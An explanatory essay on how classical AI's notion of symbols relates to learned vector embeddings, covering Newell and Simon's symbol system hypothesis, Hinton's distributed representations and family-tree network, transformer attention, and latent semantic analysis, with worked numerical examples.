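# Vector embeddings as symbols: distributed representations and the symbolic approach of classical AI

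## What is a symbol in classical AI, and what is an embedding?

Classical AI is the research programme that modelled intelligence as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. It took shape in the mid-1950s, and the philosopher John Haugeland later nicknamed it GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". A symbol in this sense is a repeatable pattern, such as the string DOG in a computer's memory, that stands for something and that a program can copy, compare and build into larger expressions. Connectionism, the rival programme, models intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths change through learning. Today's language models descend from connectionism and represent each word or piece of a word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A vector that represents something inside a network is called an embedding.

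Symbols and embeddings both stand for things and feed into further computation, but they differ in how they can be compared. The symbols DOG and CAT either match or they don't, while two vectors can be close together, far apart or anything in between. Researchers have argued for decades about how many of a symbol's functions embeddings perform. Some hold that networks have made symbols unnecessary, others that a network succeeds only to the extent that it has learned to implement symbols, and there are positions in between. Judging any of these positions requires a fairly exact idea of what a symbol was supposed to do.

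### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The standard account of symbols in classical AI comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) reports that one of these, the Logic Theorist, could prove most of the sixty-odd theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell and Simon set out the assumption behind twenty years of such work in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), printed the following year.

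Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression consists of symbol tokens (individual occurrences of symbols) in some physical relation, such as one standing next to another. Their hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that a large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, and that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system.

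Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim and compared it to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors learned what kind of cause to look for. Their evidence was the growing list of working programs, the success of symbolic models of human problem solving, and the absence of any rival hypothesis specific enough to test. The last argument was fragile because it held only until somebody produced such a rival.

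The part of the hypothesis that bears on neural networks is the claim that a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence. If this is right, a close look inside any network that shows general intelligence will reveal a symbol system. Some neural networks are universal computers, able in principle to simulate any other computer, as Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) acknowledged in *Symbolic architectures for cognition* when they listed the early networks of McCulloch and Pitts beside Turing machines. Universality doesn't settle whether a network contains a symbol system, though, because the hypothesis is a stronger claim about how an intelligent machine is organised.

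### From rewriting marks to designating things

A machine can manipulate symbols even if they don't stand for anything. Augusto gives the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape and a read-write head, that adds 2 and 3. The tape starts as 11#111, where # is a blank. The head moves right over the first two 1s, replaces the blank with a 1, continues to the end of the string, steps back and erases the last 1. After eight steps the tape holds 11111, which is 5. Each step follows a rule of the form "in this state, reading this mark, write that mark, move, and change state", so the steps would be the same whether the 1s stood for numbers, sheep or nothing.

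According to Newell and Simon, the missing element came in 1956 with list processing, a style of programming in which an item in a list can be the address of another list. Colleagues used to ask them which list held the actual data, but there was no such list, only symbols that pointed to other symbol structures.

This relation is called designation. The lecture defined it loosely as access, meaning that, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) defined it more precisely. A pattern X designates a thing Y, relative to a process P, if P's behaviour depends on Y whenever P receives X as input. A memory address is the clearest example. Given the address 2047, the processor fetches the contents of cell 2047, so changing those contents changes what the processor does next, even though the address stays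 the same. Designation also depends on the process. A process that merely adds 1 to its input uses the same bits as a number, so for that process they don't designate the cell.

Newell and colleagues argued that an intelligent machine needs symbols because nobody can assemble in advance, at the place where a computation happens, all the knowledge it will need. Knowing what to assemble would require having already done the computation. The structure at that place must therefore contain small patterns that give access to structures elsewhere.

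Designation alone is a weak requirement, however. The bent metal strip in a thermostat designates the room's temperature relative to the switch, because the switch responds to the strip and so the switch's behaviour depends on the temperature. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, repeat an old complaint that the word "symbol" becomes empty if it covers anything that denotes. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) made the complaint in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, after Simon and a co-author had tried to classify ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle, as a symbol system. Touretzky and Pomerleau wrote that this attempt had "burst the seams" of the physical symbol system hypothesis.

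Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gives a strict definition of a symbol system. It has eight parts, including arbitrary physical tokens, explicit rules that act only on the tokens' shapes, composite strings of tokens, and a meaning that can be assigned systematically to the whole system. Harnad uses a thermostat to argue that behaving in accordance with a rule is not enough to make a system symbolic. One can describe the thermostat as following the rule "below 70 degrees, turn on the furnace", but the device contains no token of that rule.

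### A rule at work

Many classical programs stored their knowledge as production rules, each with a condition to match and an action to carry out. Here is a small one, with question marks to show which items are variables:

```
IF    (chase ?x ?y)
THEN  (flee ?y ?x)
```

Suppose memory contains the expression (chase cats dogs). The program that runs the rules compares the condition with this expression one position at a time. The first items are the same pattern, so they match. The variables match any item, so ?x takes the value *cats* from the second position and ?y takes the value *dogs* from the third. The program then copies these values into the action and writes (flee dogs cats). The same rule produces (flee cats dogs) from (chase dogs cats).

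It also works on (chase wugs gorps), which no one has put into the machine before, because the rule depends on the parts of the expression and their positions, not on what a wug is. LibreTexts' *Componentiality, Computability, and Cognition* contrasts this with behaviourist accounts of language, in which a whole sentence could be a single unanalysed response.

### Six jobs

Taken together, these definitions and the example give a symbol six jobs.

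1. It stays the same across uses. Every token of DOG is the same pattern, and an expression persists until some process changes or deletes it.
2. It stands for something, in the sense of designation.
3. It gives access to a larger structure. The short pattern DOG leads to everything the program holds about dogs.
4. Its form is arbitrary with respect to its meaning. G0047 would do as well as DOG if the program used it consistently.
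5. It combines with other symbols into structures in which arrangement matters and the parts remain recoverable.
6. It can be the value of a variable in a rule, as *cats* was the value of ?x.

The jobs overlap, and a memory address does both the second and the third. Being the value of a variable comes from what production rules need, not from Newell and Simon's definition. *Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks* (Touretzky and Derthick, 1987) includes something close to it in its own list of five properties. The paper calls symbols in the programming language Lisp "mobile" because a program can easily copy a symbol's address from one place to another.

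When Newell and Simon called symbols arbitrary, they meant that a single symbol may designate any expression. They did not extend that freedom to complex expressions such as (chase cats dogs), where what is designated depends on the tokens and their arrangement. Santoro and colleagues prefer the older view of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol has its meaning by convention, as a flag stands for a country because people agree that it does. On that view a pattern is a symbol only for some interpreter. Newell's definition is also relative, but to a mechanical process rather than a person, which makes it much easier to apply to the inside of a machine.

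### Vectors and similarity

One can draw a vector of two or three numbers as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Nobody can picture a vector of thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers once wrote word vectors by hand, choosing some features and scoring every word on each. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, compares this method to a game of 20 Questions in Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. The vectors for a toy vocabulary of three words might look like this.

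| Word | Furry | Noisy | Found indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The dot product of two vectors multiplies the entries that correspond and adds up the results. For dog and cat it is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. For dog and chair it is 3, and for cat and chair it is 6. Long vectors have large dot products whatever their direction, so a common measure of similarity divides by the two lengths:

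cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of a · a. All three vectors have length 3, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or 0.89, for dog and cat, 0.33 for dog and chair, and 0.67 for cat and chair. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Doubling every number for dog would double its dot product with cat but leave the cosine at 0.89. Cat and chair are fairly similar here because one of the only three columns is "found indoors", and vectors can only be similar in the properties their numbers record.

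Training a modern network adjusts the numbers to make the network better at its task, without anyone choosing the columns. This approach goes back to experiments in the 1980s. For a language model, the task is predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. "Dog" and "cat" could both plausibly finish a sentence about what a pet sitter has to feed, but "chair" could not, so training pushes "dog" and "cat" towards similar vectors. The individual numbers seldom mean anything a person could name, and Pavlick calls them "a grab bag of stuff". Among older models, GPT-3 uses 12,288 numbers per token and a version of Llama 3 uses 4,096.

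Quanta Magazine cautions that such coordinates relate words only to one another, never to actual dogs. This is a fair worry about a model trained only on text, but it doesn't obviously favour symbols, because Harnad had raised the same worry about them. He compared the problem to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, going from one meaningless string to the next. He proposed connectionist networks as part of the solution, since a network can learn to connect names with sensory input.

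### Local and distributed representation

In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing, so dog might be (1, 0, 0), cat (0, 1, 0) and chair (0, 0, 1). Any two different vectors have a dot product of zero, so they don't encode that a dog is more like a cat than like a chair. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, call a local representation "a wonderful proxy" for a symbolic one, because each vector corresponds to exactly one symbol and a sequence of vectors fully preserves the original sequence of symbols. The drawback is that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs vectors 100,000 numbers long.

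In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. In the toy table, for example, "found indoors" contributes to all three words. This sharing changes what a network learns from experience. Suppose a unit has to learn which things need feeding, starts with all its weights at zero, and is trained on a single example, the dog. A simple learning rule adds the dog's vector to the weights, which become (2, 2, 1). The unit's response to any word is the dot product of the weights with that word's vector, so the cat now scores 8 even though the unit was never trained on it. The chair also scores 3, which is an error, though the score is lower than the cat's. With local vectors, training on the dog would leave both the cat and the chair at zero.

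Distributed schemes can also lose information. Ferrone and Zanzotto describe six symbols by the number of vowels, consonants and non-letter characters in each, so each vector has three numbers instead of six. But two of the symbols, the opening and closing brackets, get identical vectors, and no later step could separate them. More dimensions and better features remove that collision. Combining vectors is a harder problem, for both local and distributed schemes. If the word vectors in a sentence are added together, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum, which doesn't record who is chasing whom.

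### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. As an example, we can follow the last word of the unfinished sentence "The dog chased the cats because it" through a transformer.

The model's software first replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. Suppose "it" is number 433. That number doesn't reflect the word's meaning, and a different list would have given the word another number. The model uses the number to look up row 433 of the embedding table, a grid with one row of learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up the row is mathematically the same as multiplying the table by a local vector with a 1 in place 433 and zeros elsewhere.

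So a transformer begins with something Newell would have recognised, an arbitrary pattern, such as 433, that works as an address. The row at that address is not arbitrary in the same way, because training has placed it near the rows of words that people use similarly.

The row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position in the text. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The row for "it" is the same in every sentence, but the stream can differ because each layer can add information from the surrounding words, for instance that this "it" probably refers to the dog.

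Attention is the part of the layer that moves that information from one position to another. At each position, the model multiplies the stream by each of three learned grids of numbers to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. One can think of the query as a description of the information to look for, the key as a label for the information available at a position, and the value as the information itself. The model takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at each position up to and including its own, and scales the results by a constant. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

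Suppose the scores are 3 for "dog", 1 for "cats" and 0 for "chased", leaving out the other words. The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight, sums the results, multiplies the sum by another learned grid, and adds the result to the stream at "it". A real layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned grids, then applies another network to each position separately. The model also supplies information about word order, because dot products between the words' own vectors don't depend on it.

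Attention is therefore a kind of lookup, but a query matches every key to some degree and returns a blend, whereas a memory address returns the exact contents of one cell. Here the blend is mostly "dog" with some "cats" mixed in. If the score for "dog" had been 10, its weight would have passed 99.9 per cent, and the result would have been almost the same as retrieving "dog" alone.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at "it" with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities by the same method. The software picks a token, perhaps "was", adds its number to the end of the text, and runs the process again. Ferrone and Zanzotto observed that symbols remain in neural networks in general only as inputs and outputs, which is accurate for a transformer's token numbers.

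## How did learned embeddings come out of a dispute about symbols?

In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist then well outside the mainstream of AI because he worked on neural networks instead of symbol manipulation. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming, as most people in AI did, that somebody would have to build the meanings of words into a machine by hand. Today's language models start training without anything like a dictionary, and Wright isn't sure that even Hinton fully foresaw this in 1983.

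In the work they published in the 1980s, Hinton and his colleagues wanted networks to do what symbols do, rather than to abolish symbols. Some of the work that led to embeddings began as an attempt to build symbolic structures out of patterns of activity.

### An implementation with extra operations

The fullest early statement of their position is the 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations*. In it, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart saw distributed representations as a way of implementing production systems and semantic networks, which store knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links, in parallel hardware. They wrote that it would be wrong to see them as an alternative to such schemes. Hinton later took a less conciliatory position, denying that there are symbols in the head.

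Hinton and colleagues added the proviso that the implementation would change what the schemes could do. A conventional computer stores each item at an address, so it is bad at finding an item from a partial description that may contain mistakes, such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician". In a distributed memory, the description switches on some of a pattern's units, and the connections between units fill in the rest. They put generalisation and choosing the rule that best fits a situation in the same class as this kind of recall. Someone designing a symbolic model could then treat all of these as primitive operations, much as a programmer treats addition.

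They worked through what this would mean for a semantic network, where facts about a type, such as apes, should pass down to its instances. Suppose the pattern for each kind of ape has one part that all apes share and another part of its own. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from both parts change, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like them, the corrections weaken the connections from the shared part, and the network associates liking onions mainly with chimpanzees. A semantic network with one unit per concept needs a separate procedure to generalize in this way.

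Arbitrary pairings are harder for a distributed scheme because similar patterns tend to have similar effects, even when this is unwanted. Words are an example, since you can predict almost nothing about a word's meaning from its spelling. To show that the difficulty was manageable, Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 randomly chosen meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. It produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. After they removed one intermediate unit, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word. A network with one unit per word would have lost one word completely and kept the rest intact.

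Hinton and colleagues also suspected that symbolic descriptions would prove approximate. In a distributed network, many rules that partly fit a situation can apply at once, each to the degree that it is relevant, which a production system cannot easily express. This suspicion does not quite fit the word "implementing", because if a network implemented a production system exactly, the system's rules would describe the network's behavior completely.

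### Patterns that do the work of pointers

Adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" loses the information about who chases whom. Hinton and colleagues had another reason not to represent a whole as the sum of its parts. They had already made the ape pattern part of the chimpanzee pattern to express that a chimpanzee is a kind of ape, so they couldn't use the same method to express that "cats" is a component of a sentence.

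They solved this by combining each part's identity with its role before adding the patterns together. The pattern for cats-as-agent is new and doesn't contain the pattern for cats. The whole is the sum of these identity/role patterns, plus some features that belong only to the whole. "Dogs chase cats" then has a different sum from "cats chase dogs", because it includes dogs-as-agent and cats-as-patient.

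Hinton and colleagues connected this to Newell's account of symbols. They described the essence of symbol processing as the ability to expand any part of a structure into an equally rich whole, and to pack a whole into a reduced form that can be part of a larger structure. In the sentence "Mary doubts that cats chase dogs", for example, the thing Mary doubts is itself a sentence. A conventional program stores the inner sentence in memory and puts its address, called a pointer, into the outer one.

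In the network, a reduced form of the inner sentence replaces the pointer. The network creates it by combining the full pattern for "cats chase dogs" with that sentence's role as the thing doubted. Given the pattern for the outer sentence and the role to focus on, the network can regenerate the full pattern. Unlike an address, the reduced form is derived from the content it leads to, so similar sentences can have similar reduced forms.

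Hinton and colleagues sketched a network with one group of units for an identity, one for a role, and one more for each role in the structure. Each group can hold only one pattern at a time, so the network can expand only one part of the structure at a time. They thought this might explain why people reason step by step with a brain that works in parallel. Each step of symbolic thought would be a single state of a large network. They did not specify exactly how to compute a combined pattern, and tensor products later gave one precise method.

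Hinton first proposed units for specific roles in 1981. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes their benefits and a drawback. In Lisp, the symbol for John is the same in "John hit Mary" and "Mary divorced John". With role-specific units, each unit stands for a feature in a role, such as "the agent is male", so John has quite different patterns in the two sentences. This is useful for retrieval. To fill the gap in "c-ip", for example, it is more efficient to search for words that start with *c* than for every word containing a *c*. But the network then needs extra machinery to recognise that the John who hit Mary is the John whom Mary divorced, while Lisp does not, because it uses the same symbol for both. Hinton's solution was to give each concept one standard pattern as well, with machinery to translate between this and the role-specific ones.

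### Running rules on distributed patterns

David Touretzky and Hinton, both at Carnegie Mellon, made the most literal attempt to run symbolic rules on patterns of this kind. Touretzky and Hinton, in *Symbols Among the Neurons* (1985), described the early versions, and Touretzky and Hinton (1988), in *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, gave the full account. The system's memory holds triples of letters from a 25-letter alphabet, such as (F A B). A typical rule looks like this:

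```
IF    (?x A B) and (?x C D)
THEN  add (G ?x P), delete (?x R ?x)
```

If memory contains (F A B) and (F C D), the variable ?x takes the value F, and the system adds (G F P) and deletes (F R F). The rule must not fire on (F A B) and (G C D), because ?x would need two values.

There are 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 possible triples. Touretzky and Hinton covered them with 2,000 memory units. Each unit responds to six letters in each of the three positions, and so to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples. To store a triple, the system switches on every unit that covers it, about 28 units. One active unit is therefore weak evidence of what is in memory, but the 28 together identify (F A B) quite reliably, since two unrelated triples share less than one unit on average.

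Matching a rule means finding the right two triples, the right rule and the right value for the variable. The network has two further copies of the memory, and the units in each copy inhibit one another so that only one triple can stay active there. A separate group of units represents the rules, with 40 units for each rule, and another group of 333 units represents the value of the variable. Units excite compatible units and inhibit rival ones. For example, the units for the rule above support triples ending in A B in one copy and triples ending in C D in the other, while the units for the value F support triples beginning with F in both. The network starts in a noisy state and settles as the noise falls, ideally into the one state that satisfies all of these constraints. Connections from the rule units back to memory then open, and the units for F select the connections that write (G F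 P).

The system ran a loop of six rules overnight and made no errors in more than 1,000 rule firings. Each match took about 90 seconds on the computer that simulated the network. Touretzky and Hinton concluded that this disproved any claim that networks with distributed representations could not possibly implement symbol processing.

They were right about that, but the system was very limited. Every rule had two conditions and a single variable, which had to come first in both. The network could hold only one variable binding at a time, so it could not have run the rule that turns (chase cats dogs) into (flee dogs cats). Touretzky and Hinton set all the weights themselves, by calculation and by trial and error. The memory also confused similar items. They counted a triple as present if at least 75 per cent of its units were active, but after they stored five very similar triples, a triple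 they had not stored had 86 per cent of its units active on average. With randomly chosen triples, they had to store about 20 before an unstored one reached the threshold.

Touretzky and Hinton anticipated the complaint that they had merely built "a very simple production system" in a "peculiarly inefficient way", and they conceded that the system made no use of similarity between triples or between rules. It resisted damage, but it had few of the other extra operations that were supposed to justify using distributed patterns.

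### Two theories of meaning

A network can exploit similarity only if its patterns for similar things are similar. In most earlier demonstrations the experimenter had chosen the patterns, so it was hard to attribute much of the resulting generalisation to the network. Hinton's 1986 paper describes a network that learned its own patterns, and he presented it as a way to combine two theories of what a concept is.

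According to the structuralist theory, a concept is defined by its relations to other concepts, as "aunt" is by its relations to "parent", "sibling" and "spouse". The obvious network for this theory gives each concept a single unit with no internal structure and represents relations as connections between units. According to the componential theory, a concept is a set of features, so a tiger is large, striped and carnivorous, among other things. The natural network for this theory has one unit per feature and represents each concept as a pattern of activity across those units. Such a network handles similarity well, but Hinton observed that componential theories explained little about structured reasoning, where several concepts play different roles.

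The relational theory was close to the outlook of classical AI. In a 2024 talk, Hinton called it "the symbolic AI theory", in which a word gets its meaning from the roles it plays in a store of propositions (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). Hinton's idea in 1986 was to give a network only relations between arbitrary names and see whether it would learn the features itself.

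### The family-tree network

Hinton drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees are isomorphic, so each English person has an Italian counterpart in the same position. Facts about the trees take the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), and there are twelve relationships, including father, wife, aunt and nephew. The network receives the first two terms and has to produce the third. There are 104 such questions, and a few have two right answers. Colin, for instance, has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer.

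The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the units for Colin and aunt. He chose this local representation so that the input would not indicate which people are similar, and Colin's unit is no more like his sister Charlotte's than like any Italian's.

The 24 person units connect to a group of six units, and the 12 relationship units connect to another group of six. Both groups connect to a central layer of 12 units. That layer connects to a further six units, which connect to 24 output units, one per person. Since only one person unit is on at a time, the activity of the first group of six depends only on that unit's six outgoing weights. Those weights act as that person's row in a modern embedding table.

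Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights on the connections, and squashes the total x into an activity y between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The weights start as small random numbers, so at first the answers are meaningless. Hinton improved the weights with backpropagation, which calculates how much each one contributes to the error. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and their targets. Suppose the output unit for Margaret should be on but has an activity of 0.6. Hinton treated anything above 0.8 as fully on, so the unit is 0.2 too low. At an activity of y, the slope of the squashing function is y(1 − y), which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The error changes at a rate of −0.2 × 0.24 = −0.048 as the unit's total input rises, so more input would reduce the error.

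A unit in the layer below might have an activity of 0.5 and connect to Margaret's unit with a weight of 2. The error changes at a rate of −0.048 × 0.5 = −0.024 as this weight rises, so the procedure raises the weight slightly. The error also changes at a rate of −0.048 × 2 = −0.096 as the lower unit's activity rises. The procedure adds up these contributions from all 24 output units to find whether the lower unit should have been more or less active. It then repeats the calculation layer by layer, down to the weights that hold the code for Colin.

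Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions, going through them 1,500 times, and kept the other four as a test. He did this twice, with different random starting weights. One network answered all four test questions correctly and the other answered three. The test is tiny, but a network that only recorded which people tend to go together would have done worse than chance, because during training the person in each test question had appeared only with other answers.

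The codes the network learned are more persuasive than its score. One of the six units for person 1 mainly separated English from Italian people. Another encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The inputs did not specify any of these features. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so Colin's code was very similar to that of his Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. In all four test cases that Hinton displayed, the output unit for the corresponding person in the other family was also slightly active.

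None of the six units for person 1 encoded that person's sex, which is surprising in a task about relatives. Hinton explained that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, and that the sex of person 1 makes no difference. One of the six relationship units was devoted entirely to the sex of person 2. The network therefore learned features that helped it predict answers, and these needn't match the features a person would list.

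With features like these, a network can store many facts in a few general regularities, which Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, if person 1 is old and the relationship requires people of the same age, as "husband" does in these trees, then person 2 is old. Several such inferences together narrow the answer to one or two people. The network joined the two theories in that it learned features from the relations between names and reproduced those relations through interactions between the features.

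### Relations as matrices

The network's generalisation was fragile. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, reported that it had trouble when more than four facts were missing from training, and that it and a later network typically made one or two errors even with only four missing. They also pointed out that nothing made the features for a person as person 1 agree with the features for the same person as person 2, so the network could in effect learn about Colin twice.

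Linear relational embedding, their replacement, gives each concept a vector and each relation a matrix, which is a grid of numbers. To answer a question, the method multiplies the concept's vector by the relation's matrix and picks the concept whose vector is nearest to the result. Paccanaro and Hinton illustrated this with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 9, where counting wraps around so that 9 + 3 = 2. If the ten numbers are placed at equal steps of 36 degrees around a circle, the relation "+3" is a rotation of 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts of this kind, the method found its own arrangement of the numbers on a circle and got all 90 right.

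Training can't simply pull each result towards the right answer, because the easiest way to make all the distances small is to shrink every vector to zero. The method therefore also pushes the result away from wrong answers. If a is the vector for the first concept, R the matrix and v_i the vector for candidate i, the probability of that candidate is

P(i) = exp(−|Ra − v_i|²) / Σ_k exp(−|Ra − v_k|²)

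and training raises the probability of the correct one. The division by a total is the step that transformers use to turn scores into probabilities.

Paccanaro and Hinton held out 12 facts from the original family trees, and the method answered correctly with vectors of only three numbers. It identified Colin's aunts even after they had removed both facts about who his aunts were, so it must have inferred from the remaining facts what an aunt is and where Colin belongs in the tree. They also tried it on a real family of 49 people with 644 facts, and its accuracy fell only slowly as they removed more facts. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) reported that the method generalised better on family relationships than any previously published method, and extended it to trees and lists.

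Adding a new concept took only a few facts. In a version of the number task without wrapping, Paccanaro and Hinton left out every fact about the number 10, and the learned vectors formed a spiral with a gap where 10 should have been. The single fact that 10 + 1 = 11 was enough to place the vector for 10 in that gap. A new relation needed more facts, because it was represented by a matrix, which has more numbers to learn than a vector.

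Part of the improvement probably comes from the structure that Paccanaro and Hinton built into their method. It assumes that every fact consists of a thing, a relation and another thing, that a thing has the same vector wherever it appears, and that a relation is an operation that applies to anything. These assumptions are fairly symbolic, and the 1986 network had only the first.

### From 24 people to a language model

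In June 2025 Hinton gave a public lecture in Bristol about the family-tree network, which he called a tiny language model from 1985. According to the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, the model unified the two theories of meaning, and today's large language models "can be seen as descendants of this tiny model".

Both systems start from an index whose form carries no meaning, look up a learned vector for it, let the features of several vectors interact, and produce a score for every possible answer. Both learn their vectors from prediction errors passed back through the layers, and nobody chooses the features. There is also a plausible line of descent between them, since Paccanaro and Hinton mention a network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, which read words one at a time and predicted the next word at each step.

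However, calling the 1986 network a next-word predictor is partly hindsight. Hinton wrote at the time that he would have preferred it to complete a fact from any two of its three terms, but that he settled for predicting the third because a larger network would have learned more slowly. The network was also far smaller than current models, which have billions or trillions of parameters. Buntz reports Hinton's figure of around 1,000 weights, while the layer sizes in the 1986 paper give only 576 connections between units.

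Hinton goes further and argues that large language models are the best available model of how people understand language. He told his 2024 audience that he had introduced the small family tree model as a theory of how people learn what words mean. That model can't support his argument, because a resemblance between two artificial networks is not evidence about people. Hinton himself wrote in 1986 that backpropagation was highly implausible as an account of learning in real neural networks.

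Two design differences between the family-tree network and transformers matter more for the question of symbols than their difference in size. One is that the family-tree network gives each name a single fixed code, which works for "Colin" but not for a word with several senses, like "bank". Hinton noted in a 1986 footnote that the meaning of the whole phrase or sentence must determine which sense applies, so words can't be mapped to meanings one at a time. Transformers handle this through attention.

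The other difference is that the inputs to Hinton's network specified the roles. Hinton gave person 1 and the relationship their own groups of input units. A language model looks up "cats" in the same table whether the cats are chasing or running away, so it has to infer the roles from word order and grammar.

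## How did the words "representation" and "embedding" change their meaning?

Hinton's 1986 paper on family trees had "distributed representations" in its title. Most people in AI at the time would have taken a representation to be something a programmer writes, such as a logical statement, a production rule or a semantic network. Choosing a good notation for these was a research topic called knowledge representation. Today the word usually refers to a vector that a model learns during training and that hardly anyone can interpret.

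### Knowledge that someone can tell a machine

John McCarthy, one of the founders of classical AI, wanted programs to represent information so that they could take in new facts before anyone knew how the facts would be used. In a draft *Review of John Haugeland's "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy (1987) used Arthur Samuel's checkers program to illustrate the difficulty. The program scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of kings and control of the centre, and it learned the weights by replaying master games.

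Checkers books also contain advice that doesn't fit easily into a weighted sum. A king can pin two of the opponent's ordinary men against the edge of the board. If the pin lasts until both sides have turned their other men into kings, the pinning side has one more piece than its opponent elsewhere on the board and can win by forcing exchanges. The win may be 30 moves away, too far for the program to look ahead. A programmer could rewrite the code to handle this case, but McCarthy compared that to "education by brain surgery". He wanted people to be able to tell the program about the pin without knowing how the program worked.

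A representation in McCarthy's sense is therefore a separate statement that a program can use for any purpose. But the program has to work out which of its statements matter. The philosopher John Haugeland explained this problem in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, using a 1960 example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program must decide whether the pen is a playpen or a fountain pen. It can store the sizes of boxes and of both kinds of pen, but it also has to discover that size is the relevant fact, and the number of combinations of facts to try grows very quickly. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny and the pen might be a fountain pen. Haugeland said that a generation of work on this problem produced results "never better than dismal".

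### Representations that a network finds

In the backpropagation papers of 1986, an internal representation was a pattern of activity over hidden units, the units between input and output. The programmer chose the number of units, and training determined what they encoded. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in their Nature review *Deep learning* that hidden layers learn to represent the inputs in whatever form best helps the network predict the right outputs.

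McCarthy wanted information stored without regard to its use, whereas a hidden layer's use determines what it stores. The difference matters less when the training task is very broad. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) reports that vectors from transformers trained to fill in missing words also work very well for other tasks. Today anyone can explain the checkers pin to a language model in English without knowing anything about the model's weights.

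By the 2010s "representation learning" was the name of a field, and the International Conference on Learning Representations first met in 2013. Classical AI had a subfield called knowledge representation, but the word was now associated more with neural networks. Bengio and his co-authors describe a logic-inspired paradigm, which takes sequential reasoning to be the essence of intelligence, and a brain-inspired one, which takes the essence to be learning representations from data. Their description links representation mainly to neural networks.

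### From a mathematical map to a row of numbers

In mathematics, an embedding places one structure inside another in a way that keeps different points different and preserves the structure, as when someone draws a circle on a flat page. Words in a dictionary have no positions or distances to preserve, so a method for embedding them has to get positions and distances from elsewhere.

Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues published in 1990, computes vectors from counts of how often each word occurs in each passage of a collection.

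| Word | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| vet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Dog" and "cat" never occur in the same passage, so the dot product of their rows is zero. The method then applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for as much of the table as possible, and keeps only the strongest ones. The strongest direction here is an equal blend of passages 1 and 2, and the next is passage 3 alone. Along these two directions, "dog" and "cat" are both at (0.71, 0), "vet" is at (1.41, 0), and "chair" and "table" are both at (0, 1). The method has discarded the difference between passages 1 and 2, which was all that separated "dog" from "cat".

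A mathematician wouldn't call this an embedding, because it puts two words on the same point. Words rarely share exactly the same point in a real collection, but the compression is meant to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

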